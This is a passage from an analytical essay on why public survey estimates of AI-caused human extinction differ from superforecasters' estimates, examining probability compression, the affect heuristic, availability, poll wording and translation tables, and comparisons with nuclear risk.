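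No other choice of g and anchor would fix this. Between the 2030 and 2050 questions, the superforecasters' median rose 300-fold and the graduates' rose 1,000-fold. Compression can only make the public's answers vary less than the probabilities behind them, but here they varied more. To reproduce the rise, g would have to be about 1.2, which would exaggerate differences rather than compress them. If the graduates' 0.001% came from decimal mistakes and they meant 0.1%, their median rose only tenfold, and g would be about 0.4.

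### How much depends on the superforecasters being right

All of these calculations use the superforecasters' medians in place of the true probabilities, which are unknown. If the real chance of AI extinction by 2100 is 2%, the graduates' median is exactly right rather than an overestimate.

If we treat the experts' medians as the true probabilities, the pattern disappears. The AI experts in the XPT gave 3% for extinction by 2100, and the LEAP experts gave 62% for the harm event. The public gave lower estimates on both questions. The formula can still fit these numbers, with g at about 0.83 and an anchor of 0.3%, but then it implies that people underestimate both dangers. A simpler explanation is that the public expects less from AI than experts do. In LEAP's first three rounds, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the public predicted less AI progress than experts in 71% of forecasts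 and more in 21%. People who think AI will have little effect have good reason to give a lower chance of a major accident.

The superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, so we can't tell from their record which group should be the standard. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The XPT's public sample was much less accurate than either specialist group on the short-range questions. This is consistent with the public's answers containing more random error, but it doesn't show whether their estimates of extinction risk are too high or too low.

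The two surveys are also hard to combine, and the anchor of 10.5% comes from pairing their answers. LEAP's public consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier studies, weighted to represent the United States, and they answered nearly four years after the XPT's graduates. The superforecasters may also have been different people in the two surveys. Someone who would have said 2% for extinction in 2022 might give a different number now.

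### What would be a real test

A proper test would have the same people estimate the chances of many events with known frequencies, from about one in a million to nearly certain, and then the chance of AI extinction, all in the same format. Researchers could work out each person's g and anchor from the known events before looking at their answer about AI. If compression is the main reason for high estimates, people who compress less should give much lower numbers for AI extinction. People with similar views about AI should give similar numbers, whatever their g, if compression has little effect.

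The list should include events of middling probability, because the two versions of the formula can predict errors in opposite directions there. For an event with a true chance of 25%, the version with a 50% anchor predicts an estimate of 32%, and the version with a 10.5% anchor predicts 17%. Asking everyone again a few weeks later would help separate random error, which changes each time, from a steady pull toward an anchor.

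*A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) describes a set of forecasting questions that researchers put to AI models, members of the public and superforecasters, scoring the forecasts as the outcomes became known. These data can show whether the public's forecasts of ordinary events are more compressed than the superforecasters', but they are less useful for very rare events. If each event has a 0.38% chance, researchers would need about 2,600 questions to expect ten of the events to happen, so they would do better to study very small probabilities using risks like lightning.

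Working backward from the public's answers to what people "really" believe would be risky, even with good estimates of g and the anchor. With a 50% anchor and g at 0.3, an answer of 15% corresponds to an uncompressed probability of about 0.3%, and an answer of 10% to about 0.07%. A small change in a poll's wording might cause that five-point difference, which would change the inferred belief almost fivefold.

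## Fear, vivid images and the judged chance of disaster

Compression can raise estimates of AI extinction even among people who aren't afraid of AI, but many people would say the high estimates come from fear, because frightened people expect the worst. Psychologists have studied this link for almost fifty years, mostly with hazards such as nuclear power, and the research supports several claims that are easy to confuse. A bad feeling may make someone give a higher probability. It may also make her stop caring what the probability is, which affects her choices but gives her no reason to answer 15% rather than 1%. And a disaster that is easy to picture may seem likely even to someone who feels calm about it.

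### From an image to a number

In this research, "affect" means a sense that something is good or bad. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) says this feeling comes quickly and automatically, and people may not notice it. The affect heuristic is the shortcut of using this feeling to answer a harder question.

Suppose a pollster asks a woman for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. An image comes to mind, perhaps a killer robot from a film, and it makes her uneasy. She has no data and doesn't want to spend an hour on the question, so she takes her unease as a sign that extinction is fairly likely and picks a number to match.

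The affect heuristic, which is judging a risk by the feeling it evokes, doesn't always make people overestimate danger. A man who thinks first of the chatbot that helped him with a job application will feel good about AI and give a lower estimate of the chance of extinction. In an April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% of US adults expected AI to do more good than harm, and 31% expected more harm than good. If people had judged the chance of extinction by their general feeling about AI, that feeling should have lowered more estimates than it raised. The heuristic could still explain a high median estimate if the word "extinction" causes a much worse feeling than "AI" does.

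The main evidence comes from ratings of risk and benefit. People tend to rate riskier activities as less useful. You would expect the opposite, if anything, because very dangerous activities with little benefit tend to be banned. Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found in 1994 that this pattern was linked to how much people liked an activity. People rated the activities they liked as safer and more useful than the ones they disliked.

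Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested whether feelings lead people to judge riskier things as less beneficial. They had 54 Australian students rate 23 activities and technologies, and gave about half the students roughly five seconds per rating. Students in a hurry can't weigh pros and cons, so they should rely more on feelings. For each item, the researchers correlated the students' risk ratings with their benefit ratings, where −1 would mean the ratings were perfectly opposed and 0 that they were unrelated. The average correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were −0.71 and 0.07. But the groups were small, and for nuclear power plants neither correlation was statistically significant.

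In a second experiment, 213 students in Oregon rated three technologies, read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 out of 10. They also raised their benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, though the text didn't mention benefits. Among individual answers, the texts moved the rating they addressed in the intended direction only half the time, and in those cases the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time.

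Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the US and the UK. They found mostly the same pattern, but reading about a technology's low benefits didn't make people think it was riskier. They caution that neither the original experiment nor their own shows that feelings caused the changes in ratings. People may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", which would make the two ratings near opposites.

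None of these people gave a probability, either. A risk rating of 7 out of 10 may reflect how terrible an accident would be as well as how likely it is. We can learn very little from a change of less than one point on that scale about whether a feeling could raise an estimate from 0.38% to 2% or 15%.

### Feelings and numerical estimates

In experiments that Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky published in 1983, participants read a short newspaper report of a tragic death and then estimated how many people die each year from various causes. The report raised their estimates for many causes, about as much for unrelated causes as for similar ones. A happy story lowered the estimates. New information can't easily explain the higher estimates for unrelated causes, because one person's death in a fire is no evidence about deaths from cancer.

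Fear and anger also affect probability estimates differently. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Jennifer Lerner and three colleagues prompted fear in some members of a national US sample and anger in others. The frightened group gave higher probabilities of future harm than the angry group. Someone who is angry at AI companies might therefore give a lower estimate of extinction than someone who is afraid of AI, even if they dislike the technology equally.

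Some people dread a technology without thinking that it kills many people. In the late 1970s, Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic group, to judge the risks of 30 activities and technologies. Both groups rated nuclear power as the riskiest, yet estimated that it caused the fewest deaths in an average year. These answers were consistent, because both groups also expected a huge number of deaths in a disastrous year. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* gives nuclear war as another example of something that people greatly dread but consider fairly unlikely.

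### Where AI falls on dread and the unknown

Fischhoff and his colleagues had published the first study of those 30 activities and technologies in 1978. As *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes, respondents rated each one on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, how new it is and how severe the consequences are. Some ratings rose and fell together, so researchers could summarise most of them with two dimensions, which Slovic made famous in a 1987 article. "Dread risk" is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, deadly and potentially catastrophic. "Unknown risk" is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood. Nuclear power scored high on both dimensions.

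In April 2025, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, to rate generative AI and six other digital hazards, including phishing and identity theft (*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Only generative AI rated high on both dread and unknown risk. But the workers judged generative AI and internet browsing to be the two least risky hazards overall. For every hazard, people who felt more dread also saw more risk, while unknown risk made little difference. AI's unfamiliarity may therefore do little to make it seem dangerous.

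Participants read a description of programs such as ChatGPT that produce text, images and video. People who think a chatbot is less risky than malware may still fear a future AI that could kill everyone.

The two dimensions are also less clear-cut than usually described. *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* (Sokolowska and Rey, 2025) found both again in average ratings of a newer list of hazards, but only modest support for them in individuals' ratings. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, and found one strong dimension. It consisted mainly of dread and closely tracked people's judgments of how risky each source was. Newness and lack of knowledge didn't form a clear second dimension and partly overlapped with dread.

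Extinction scores high on dread almost by definition, because it would kill everyone and nobody could opt out of it or undo it. Someone who gives it the highest possible dread rating is describing it accurately. Her dread would be a problem for her probability estimate only if it also raised that estimate, and these studies didn't collect probability estimates.

### Caring less about the probability

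Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee showed in 2001 that strong feelings can make people less sensitive to probabilities. They asked some people how much they would pay to avoid a 1% or a 99% chance of losing $20, and asked others the same question about a painful but harmless electric shock. The table gives the median answers.

| Possible outcome | Price to avoid a 1% chance | Price to avoid a 99% chance |
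|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People would pay 18 times as much to avoid the higher chance when money was at stake, but less than one and a half times as much when it was the shock. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this "probability neglect" in 2002. He argued that when people feel strongly about a bad outcome, they focus on how bad it is and largely ignore how likely it is.

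Because of probability neglect, someone who puts the chance of AI extinction at 0.01% and someone who puts it at 10% may support the same law equally strongly, so we can infer little from support for regulation about the probabilities people have in mind. But Rottenstreich and Hsee told their participants the probabilities. Their result, like probability weighting, is about how people use a probability they already have, and it can't explain why people answer 15% when a pollster asks for an estimate. At most, probability neglect could make the estimates more careless, because someone who thinks any chance of extinction is unacceptable has little reason to work out whether it is 1% or 10%.

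### How easily the disaster comes to mind

In 1973 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. They asked whether letters such as K appear more often as the first letter of English words or as the third. K is more common as the third letter, but most people chose the first because words that begin with K are easier to think of.

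People can imagine an AI extinction or remember films about one, though none has happened. Steven Sherman and three colleagues found in 1985 that imagining an event can make it seem more or less likely, depending on how easy it is to imagine. They asked students to picture themselves catching an invented disease. Students thought they were more likely to catch it after imagining symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely after trying to imagine symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver.

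So availability could push estimates of AI extinction either way. People can easily picture an army of robots, which may raise their estimates. It is harder to picture an AI killing everyone by a method humans haven't thought of, and someone who tries and fails may decide that it can't happen. Rethink Priorities also suggests that extinction may be too abstract to cause much worry, while losing a job to AI is concrete.

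Availability and affect are hard to separate because the examples that come to mind often bring feelings with them, as Finucane and colleagues acknowledge. Efendic and colleagues mention later research in which changing what people recalled affected their risk judgments more than changing their feelings did. If this is also true of AI, a fan of films about robot uprisings could estimate a high chance of extinction without being afraid.

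No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of vividness on estimates of AI extinction. Researchers could test it by giving one group a dry list of the steps by which AI might kill everyone, and another group the same steps as a detailed story with named people and places. Both groups would get the same argument, so if the story produced higher estimates, vividness would be the likely cause. Those higher estimates would be hard to defend, since every added detail makes a particular story less likely.

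### Worry about AI and estimates of extinction

Everyday fear of AI seems unlikely to be the main reason for high estimates, because most people don't report much of it. From an April 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of US adults worried little or not at all in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. Another 21% worried a fair amount, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more.

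The June 2023 poll with the 15% median also asked about daily worry. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) puts the share who worried at most a little at 68%, which leaves 32% who worried more. Because the median was 15%, at least half the population would give an estimate of 15% or more. Even if all of that 32% did so, at least another 18% of the population must have given such an estimate while worrying little or not at all. That is more than a quarter of the less worried group, and the true share is probably higher.

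This makes constant anxiety a poor explanation for the 15%. It doesn't rule out the affect heuristic, because someone who never thinks about AI can still feel briefly alarmed when a pollster mentions extinction, and that may be enough to affect her answer.

Answers about worry also depend heavily on how pollsters ask. Around the same time, 46% of Americans in a YouGov poll said they were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people could have meant that the outcome was likely, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that they felt anxious about it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that pessimism about AI outweighs optimism. Americans may well have become more pessimistic since 2023, but people report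 more worry when a question names a danger than when it asks about daily life, so the CBS result isn't comparable with the 72%.

Rethink Priorities also found that, in the April poll, people who expected more harm than good from AI tended to worry more, after adjusting for traits such as age, income and party. People who thought extinction more likely also worried more, but this link was weaker. Much of the everyday worry about AI is therefore probably about things other than extinction.

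*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) offers some indirect support for the affect heuristic. US voters rated large-scale AI risks as more likely than AI experts did, and their answers for different risks were more closely linked than the experts' were. Voters who thought misuse of AI likely, for instance, also tended to expect political and economic trouble. A general bad feeling about AI would produce this pattern, but so would a reasonable belief that one kind of trouble leads to another.

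Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran the nearest thing to a direct experiment, and the University of Zurich announced their results in 2025. They showed 10,800 people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of present harm or a benefit. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. However, being more concerned about a catastrophe doesn't necessarily mean judging it more probable. The headlines may also have persuaded people, not just frightened them, since learning that some scientists expect a catastrophe is a reason to take the possibility more seriously. The talk that Kestin and Soares studied has the same problem, because the audience heard arguments as well as disturbing ideas.

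The XPT follow-up gives another reason to doubt that fear determines the number. The graduates' estimates were 600,000 times lower when they saw a new response format and a list of rare events, and it is hard to believe that their fear fell by anything like that much. The list may have calmed them a little, but a feeling has no natural conversion into a percentage, so even a frightened person has to get her number from somewhere else. Fear may still make her choose a higher point on the scale she is given.

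### When fear is a reasonable response

Even a strong correlation between fear and high estimates wouldn't show that fear causes them, because a high estimate can also cause fear. Someone who reads the arguments and concludes that AI has a 15% chance of killing everyone she loves has good reason to be afraid. In a survey, her answers would look the same as those of someone who felt afraid first and picked a number to match.

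Feelings can be informative when they come from experience. A nurse may feel uneasy about a patient before she can say why, because she has seen many patients, learned what happened to them, and noticed signs that went with trouble in the past. Nobody has had that kind of practice with AI extinction, so dread among the public and a superforecaster's feeling that the whole idea is far-fetched both deserve little trust. Such feelings could make estimates too low as well as too high.

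It would be more useful to test whether people's estimates respond to information that should make no difference. The nuclear power experiment did this by giving students information about safety and measuring changes in their ratings of benefits. For AI, researchers could ask people for the probability of extinction, tell half of them that an AI system had discovered a valuable new medicine, and then ask everyone again. Someone who reasons about what AI can do might keep the same estimate, or even raise it because the discovery shows that AI is becoming more capable. If people lower their estimates, they are probably answering from a general feeling about AI.

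## Turning "somewhat likely" into a number

Most polls about AI extinction offer answers in words, such as "somewhat likely" or "moderate risk", instead of asking for a number, so people don't have to deal with decimals. In one such poll in September 2026, 63% of US adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The 63% is a share of people, so it can't be compared directly with the superforecasters' 0.38%, which is a probability. To compare the two groups, we would need to know what probability people have in mind when they say "moderate".

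### Four polls and their wording

The 63% comes from an online poll of 2,064 adults that Public First, a London polling company, ran for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. A Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社), *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), divides that 22% into 15% who saw a small risk and 7% who saw none. The remaining 15% gave no answer.

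Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, measured concern instead. 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

Two other polls asked how likely the outcome was. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in May and June, in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 US adults from 23 to 27 October, and 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity.

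| Poll | Question | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | How likely extinction because of AI is | Likely | 27% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | Somewhat or very likely | 53% |
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | How large the risk is that AI could destroy humanity | Moderate or higher | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned people are that AI could threaten human survival | Somewhat or very concerned | 73% |

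All four polls took place within a year, yet the shares range from 27% to 73%. News may explain some of the difference, because Public First began its poll the day after newspapers reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted AI companies to slow down. But the Yahoo/YouGov poll came seven months before The Argument's and its share was nearly twice as high, so much of the spread probably comes from differences in the questions.

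### Likelihood, risk and concern

If a surgeon tells a patient that an operation has a 1% chance of killing him, the risk is significant, but neither of them would say that the patient is likely to die. Someone who puts the chance of AI extinction at 1% could therefore call the risk significant and be very concerned about it, yet deny that extinction is likely. She would be among the worried majority in the Politico and Quinnipiac polls but not in The Argument's poll.

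The verbs matter too. A person can be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity, in the sense of having the means, and still doubt that it ever *will*. Quinnipiac asked about a threat to humanity's survival, which is weaker still because humanity might survive the threat.

Headlines can lose these distinctions. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a judgment about the size of a risk as fear, and Landymore's headline reported it as terror. The Argument's results show that the judgment and the feeling can differ widely. Only 6% of its voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely but did not name AI.

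In April 2023, YouGov asked the same 1,000 US citizens about both likelihood and concern. It found that 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end the human race, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned that it would. The gap was much larger for an act of God, which 62% thought was at least somewhat likely to end humanity but only 42% were concerned about. So the two questions don't necessarily measure the same thing, even though they gave similar results for AI.

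In that poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race in general, slightly fewer than were concerned about AI ending it. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a specific event to be more probable than a broader one that includes it. It could also mean that people don't use "concerned" to express a probability.

Some polls also ask about AI risk under a condition. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Someone who expects proper safeguards can agree with that statement and still be optimistic.

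### The same word for different numbers

Even if every poll asked about likelihood, people would mean different things by "likely". In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, a senior official who had worked on the report, had meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

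In 1986, Thomas Wallsten and four colleagues measured such differences by showing people partly coloured spinners. Participants judged how well phrases such as "probable" and "doubtful" described the chance of the pointer landing on the colour. Each person was fairly consistent, but every phrase covered a range of probabilities, and that range varied a good deal from person to person.

The number people attach to a phrase also depends on the event it describes. In another 1986 study, Wallsten and two colleagues found that people gave the same phrase a higher number when the event was common. A "slight chance" of rain in London sounds like a higher probability than a "slight chance" of rain in the Sahara. Elke Weber and Denis Hilton found in 1990 that the severity of a medical condition also affected how people read probability words, but this effect is hard to isolate because severe illnesses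 tend to be rare. Adam Harris and Adam Corner separated severity from rarity in 2011 and found that people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the outcome was worse.

Those people were interpreting someone else's words, while a poll respondent chooses her own. In a 2003 study, Anthony Patt and Daniel Schrag found that people tended to choose stronger probability words for a more damaging weather event than for a less damaging one with the same probability. If people do this for extinction, a respondent might call it "somewhat likely" when she would call equally probable rain "unlikely."

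Defining the words helps less than you might expect. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, publishes a numerical range for each probability term it uses. David Budescu and his colleagues gave people sentences from its reports and asked what numbers the terms stood for. Mandel and Irwin describe how the answers often fell outside the official ranges, even when people could look up the ranges. They were also closer to the middle of the scale than the IPCC intended, which is another case of compression. Printing the range next to the word in each sentence worked better, and later studies found the same in 24 countries.

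Mandel and Irwin ran their own experiment comparing words, numerical ranges and both together. Participants read a fictional intelligence report about 1,000 displaced civilians. An analyst judged it "likely" or "unlikely" that half of them would survive, or that half would die, and participants used a slider to estimate the probability the analyst had in mind.

All the participants had first seen NATO's list of probability terms, and most had seen the numbers that go with them. Even so, those who saw only words in the report interpreted them less in line with NATO's definitions and distinguished less clearly between "likely" and "unlikely". People who saw both a word and a range did no better than those who saw the range alone. Poll respondents usually get no definitions, so their words are probably at least as hard to translate into numbers.

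Adding a word to a small number may even make people's estimates less accurate. Mandel and Irwin mention a 2016 study by Peter Knapp and colleagues on the side effects of a cancer treatment. Some participants read a word such as "common" with "up to 1 in 10", and others read only the number. Both groups overestimated the risk, but those who saw the word overestimated it far more.

### How the list of answers changes the choice

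People pick the best answer on the list, so the meaning of each answer depends on the others. Suppose a woman puts the chance of AI extinction at 10%. If her choices are "very likely", "somewhat likely", "not very likely" and "not at all likely", she has to decide between the middle two. She may choose "somewhat likely" because "not very likely" sounds too dismissive of a 10% chance that everyone dies. Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll offered "only slightly likely", which would suit her better. If she chose that, she would no longer be counted among those who think extinction is at least somewhat or moderately likely, though her opinion would be the same.

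The wording of the lowest answer can also affect what people choose. In a 2023 YouGov poll, the lowest answer was that it was "impossible" for AI to end the human race, and 10% chose it. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million could honestly choose "not at all likely" but not "impossible", so she would have to choose the next answer up. A British poll, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), asked whether that possibility was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". With only two answers, people who put the chance at 5% and people who put it at 95% might both choose "realistic".

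In the Politico poll, "moderate" was the middle of five levels of risk and the most common answer. Some of the 26% who chose it may have taken the middle option because they had no definite view, much like people who answer fifty-fifty.

Respondents can also accept statements that are hard to reconcile. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence, as Android Central reported, and 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% gave both answers (61 + 53 − 100). They could be consistent, because people might use a fairly stupid AI to do enormous damage. But if "likely" means more than 55%, each of them would have to believe there is at least a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity without ever surpassing human intelligence. It seems more plausible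 that many of them used "somewhat likely" to mean "this could happen".

### One poll and two translation tables

The full distribution of answers to the Politico poll is known, so the poll can show how much the choice of numbers matters. NATO's table, which gives high numbers, defines "highly likely" as more than 90%, "likely" as 60% to 90%, "even chance" as 40% to 60%, "unlikely" as 10% to 40% and "highly unlikely" as less than 10%.

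The European Union's table for the side effects of medicines gives much lower numbers. A "very common" side effect affects more than 1 in 10 patients, a "common" one between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, an "uncommon" one between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, a "rare" one between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and a "very rare" one fewer than 1 in 10,000.

Neither table uses the poll's words, so the conversion below matches the poll's answers to the tables' ranges in order, from highest to lowest. Each answer counts as the midpoint of its range, except "no risk", which counts as zero. The conversion excludes the 15% who gave no answer.

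| Answer | Share of adults | NATO table | EU medicines table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 95% | 55% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 75% | 50 in 1,000 or so (5.5%) |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 50% | 0.55% |
| Small risk | 15% | 25% | 0.055% |
| No risk | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| **Median** | | **50%** | **0.55%** |
| **Mean** | | **56%** | **12%** |

With NATO's numbers, the public's median is about 130 times the superforecasters' 0.38%. With the EU's numbers, the same answers give a median of 0.55%, and the gap almost disappears.

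Using the ends of the ranges instead of the midpoints widens the spread further. The NATO table then gives a median anywhere from 40% to 60% and a mean anywhere from 46% to 67%. The EU table gives a median anywhere from 0.1% to 1% and a mean anywhere from 2% to 23%.

Both tables fit some answers badly. An "even chance" is probably more than most people mean by a moderate risk, and 55% is too low for "almost certain". Raising that last figure to 95% in the EU column lifts the mean from 12% to 20% but leaves the median at 0.55%. The mean in that column depends almost entirely on the 17% who said "almost certain", so it matters whether they meant that AI will destroy humanity or only that it could.

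The people who gave no answer can affect the result as much as the table does. Newspapers reported that 63% of all adults saw at least a moderate risk, but the share was 74% (63 / 85) among those who answered. The median answer would still be "moderate" if the missing 15% all thought the risk was small or zero, but it would rise to "significant" if they all thought it was significant or higher. "Significant" is 75% in the NATO column and 5.5% in the EU column. An analyst who counted each missing answer as 50%, assuming these people had no idea, would also raise the EU median tenfold, from 0.55% to 5.5%.

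### Reading "somewhat likely" as more than 55%

One published comparison of extinction estimates converted answers to YouGov's April 2023 poll in a similar way. It took "somewhat likely" to mean more than 55% and put the public's median for AI slightly below that, possibly at 50%. This would be more than three times the median that Rethink Priorities got two months later when it asked for a percentage.

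The first step is reasonable if "likely" means "more likely than not". Of YouGov's respondents, 17% thought AI was very likely to cause extinction and 27% thought it somewhat likely. Because these total 44%, less than half, the median respondent gave a lower answer or said she was unsure. But we can infer from the conversion only that her estimate was below 55%, so it could as easily be 1% as 50%.

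Even this conclusion is doubtful because some people were unsure. In the same poll, 16% were unsure whether humanity would end within ten years. If about as many were unsure about AI, the 44% would be 52% of those with an opinion (44 / 84). The median answer would then be "somewhat likely", and the same reasoning would put the median probability above 55% instead of below it.

Surveys that asked for numbers give some idea of where "somewhat likely" begins. In YouGov's poll, 34% thought it at least somewhat likely that humanity would go extinct from any cause within 100 years. In the 2018 survey on Mechanical Turk, where people typed a percentage for the same period, only 13% answered 50% or more, and the median was 5%. If the two groups had similar views, many of the 34% would have given a number below 50%, and the cut-off for "somewhat likely" would be somewhere between 5% and 50%. This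 is a rough check, because the surveys were five years apart and used different samples, but it counts against 55%.

The two Rethink Priorities polls also suggest that many people who say "not at all likely" would give a number above zero if asked for one. In April 2023, 46% of respondents thought it "not at all likely" that AI would cause extinction within 50 years. In June, when respondents gave a percentage for extinction by 2100, only an estimated 13% answered exactly zero. The later date and the public statement that respondents read in June probably raised some of the June answers.

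### Polls without a time limit

YouGov's question about AI had no end date. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely in her lifetime could still think it likely at some point in the next million years.

The length of the period can change the right answer, even if the yearly risk stays the same. If the chance of extinction is 0.1% every year, it adds up to about 1% over ten years, 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. Someone who believes this should call extinction very unlikely over ten years and likely over a thousand. At a constant yearly rate, the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 would pass 50% after about 14,000 years. Few people would expect the risk from AI to stay constant for that long, but a question without a date doesn't rule it out.

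More people call extinction likely when asked about a longer period. Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of US adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. In YouGov's poll, the share who thought extinction from any cause was at least somewhat likely rose from 18% for the next decade to 34% for the next century and 51% for the next millennium. When the question had no time limit, 70% thought nuclear weapons alone were at least somewhat likely to cause extinction.

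The missing date therefore probably explains part of the difference between YouGov's 44% and Rethink Priorities' 22%. We can't say how much, because the polls also used different answer options, and people may take "moderately likely" to mean a higher probability than "somewhat likely". The Politico question also lacks a date, since The Express Tribune describes it as being about the risk of AI "eventually" destroying humanity.

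### Trends and rankings

None of this matters much if a pollster keeps asking the same question. YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov found 43% that November. By the end of 2024 the share was 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. YouGov later reported that it rose again after March 2025. "Somewhat concerned" was presumably about equally vague each time, so the fall and the rise probably reflect real changes in opinion.

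Changes within groups can be informative for the same reason. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups answered the same question, so its wording can't explain why concern rose in only one of them. Comparing two groups at one time is less reliable, because they may use the words differently. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. Some of that gap could come from younger people saying "concerned" more readily, though they were also more likely to expect extinction within ten years.

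When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race instead of AI, 41% were concerned. Because the wording changed, we can't treat that number as part of the same trend as the others.

Polls that use words instead of numbers can also rank dangers, as long as people judge all of them on the same scale. The ranking still depends on the question. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of extinction by concern and seventh by likelihood.

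Answers in words can be stable. YouGov ran two polls that April. In the first, it asked whether people were concerned after mentioning fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". In the second, it asked that question later, added eight other causes of extinction and let people say that extinction from AI was impossible. Both times, 46% were concerned. The XPT graduates' numbers, by contrast, changed enormously with the format of the question. But words may be stable partly because they are coarse. A graduate whose estimate went from 2% to 1 in 30 million could have said "not very likely" both times.

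The same coarseness limits what we can learn from a trend. When the share of concerned Americans fell from 46% to 36%, millions of people may have decided that AI was far less dangerous than they had thought, or most of those who changed their answers may have moved only from just above the line between "somewhat" and "not very" concerned to just below it.

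## The same judgments about nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids

In the XPT, the graduates' median estimate of the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 was 27 times the superforecasters', compared with 5 times for AI. The graduates' median was 2% for both dangers, while the superforecasters' was 0.074% for nuclear weapons, about a fifth of their figure for AI. If something peculiar to AI made people overestimate the chance that it will end humanity, their estimates for other dangers should be closer to the superforecasters' than their estimate for AI is.

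### Nuclear war and AI in the same survey

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about smaller nuclear disasters, including a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table lists several of these questions with those on AI, starting with the events superforecasters thought most likely.

| Question | Public | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people by 2030 | 7% | 4% | 1.8 |
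| Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | 10% | 4% | 2.5 |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2030 | 4% | 0.5% | 8 |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 2% | 0.38% | 5 |
| Nuclear extinction by 2100 | 2% | 0.074% | 27 |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 1% | 0.03% | 33 |
| Nuclear extinction by 2050 | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Nuclear extinction by 2030 | 1% | 0.001% | 1,000 |
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.001% | 0.0001% | 10 |

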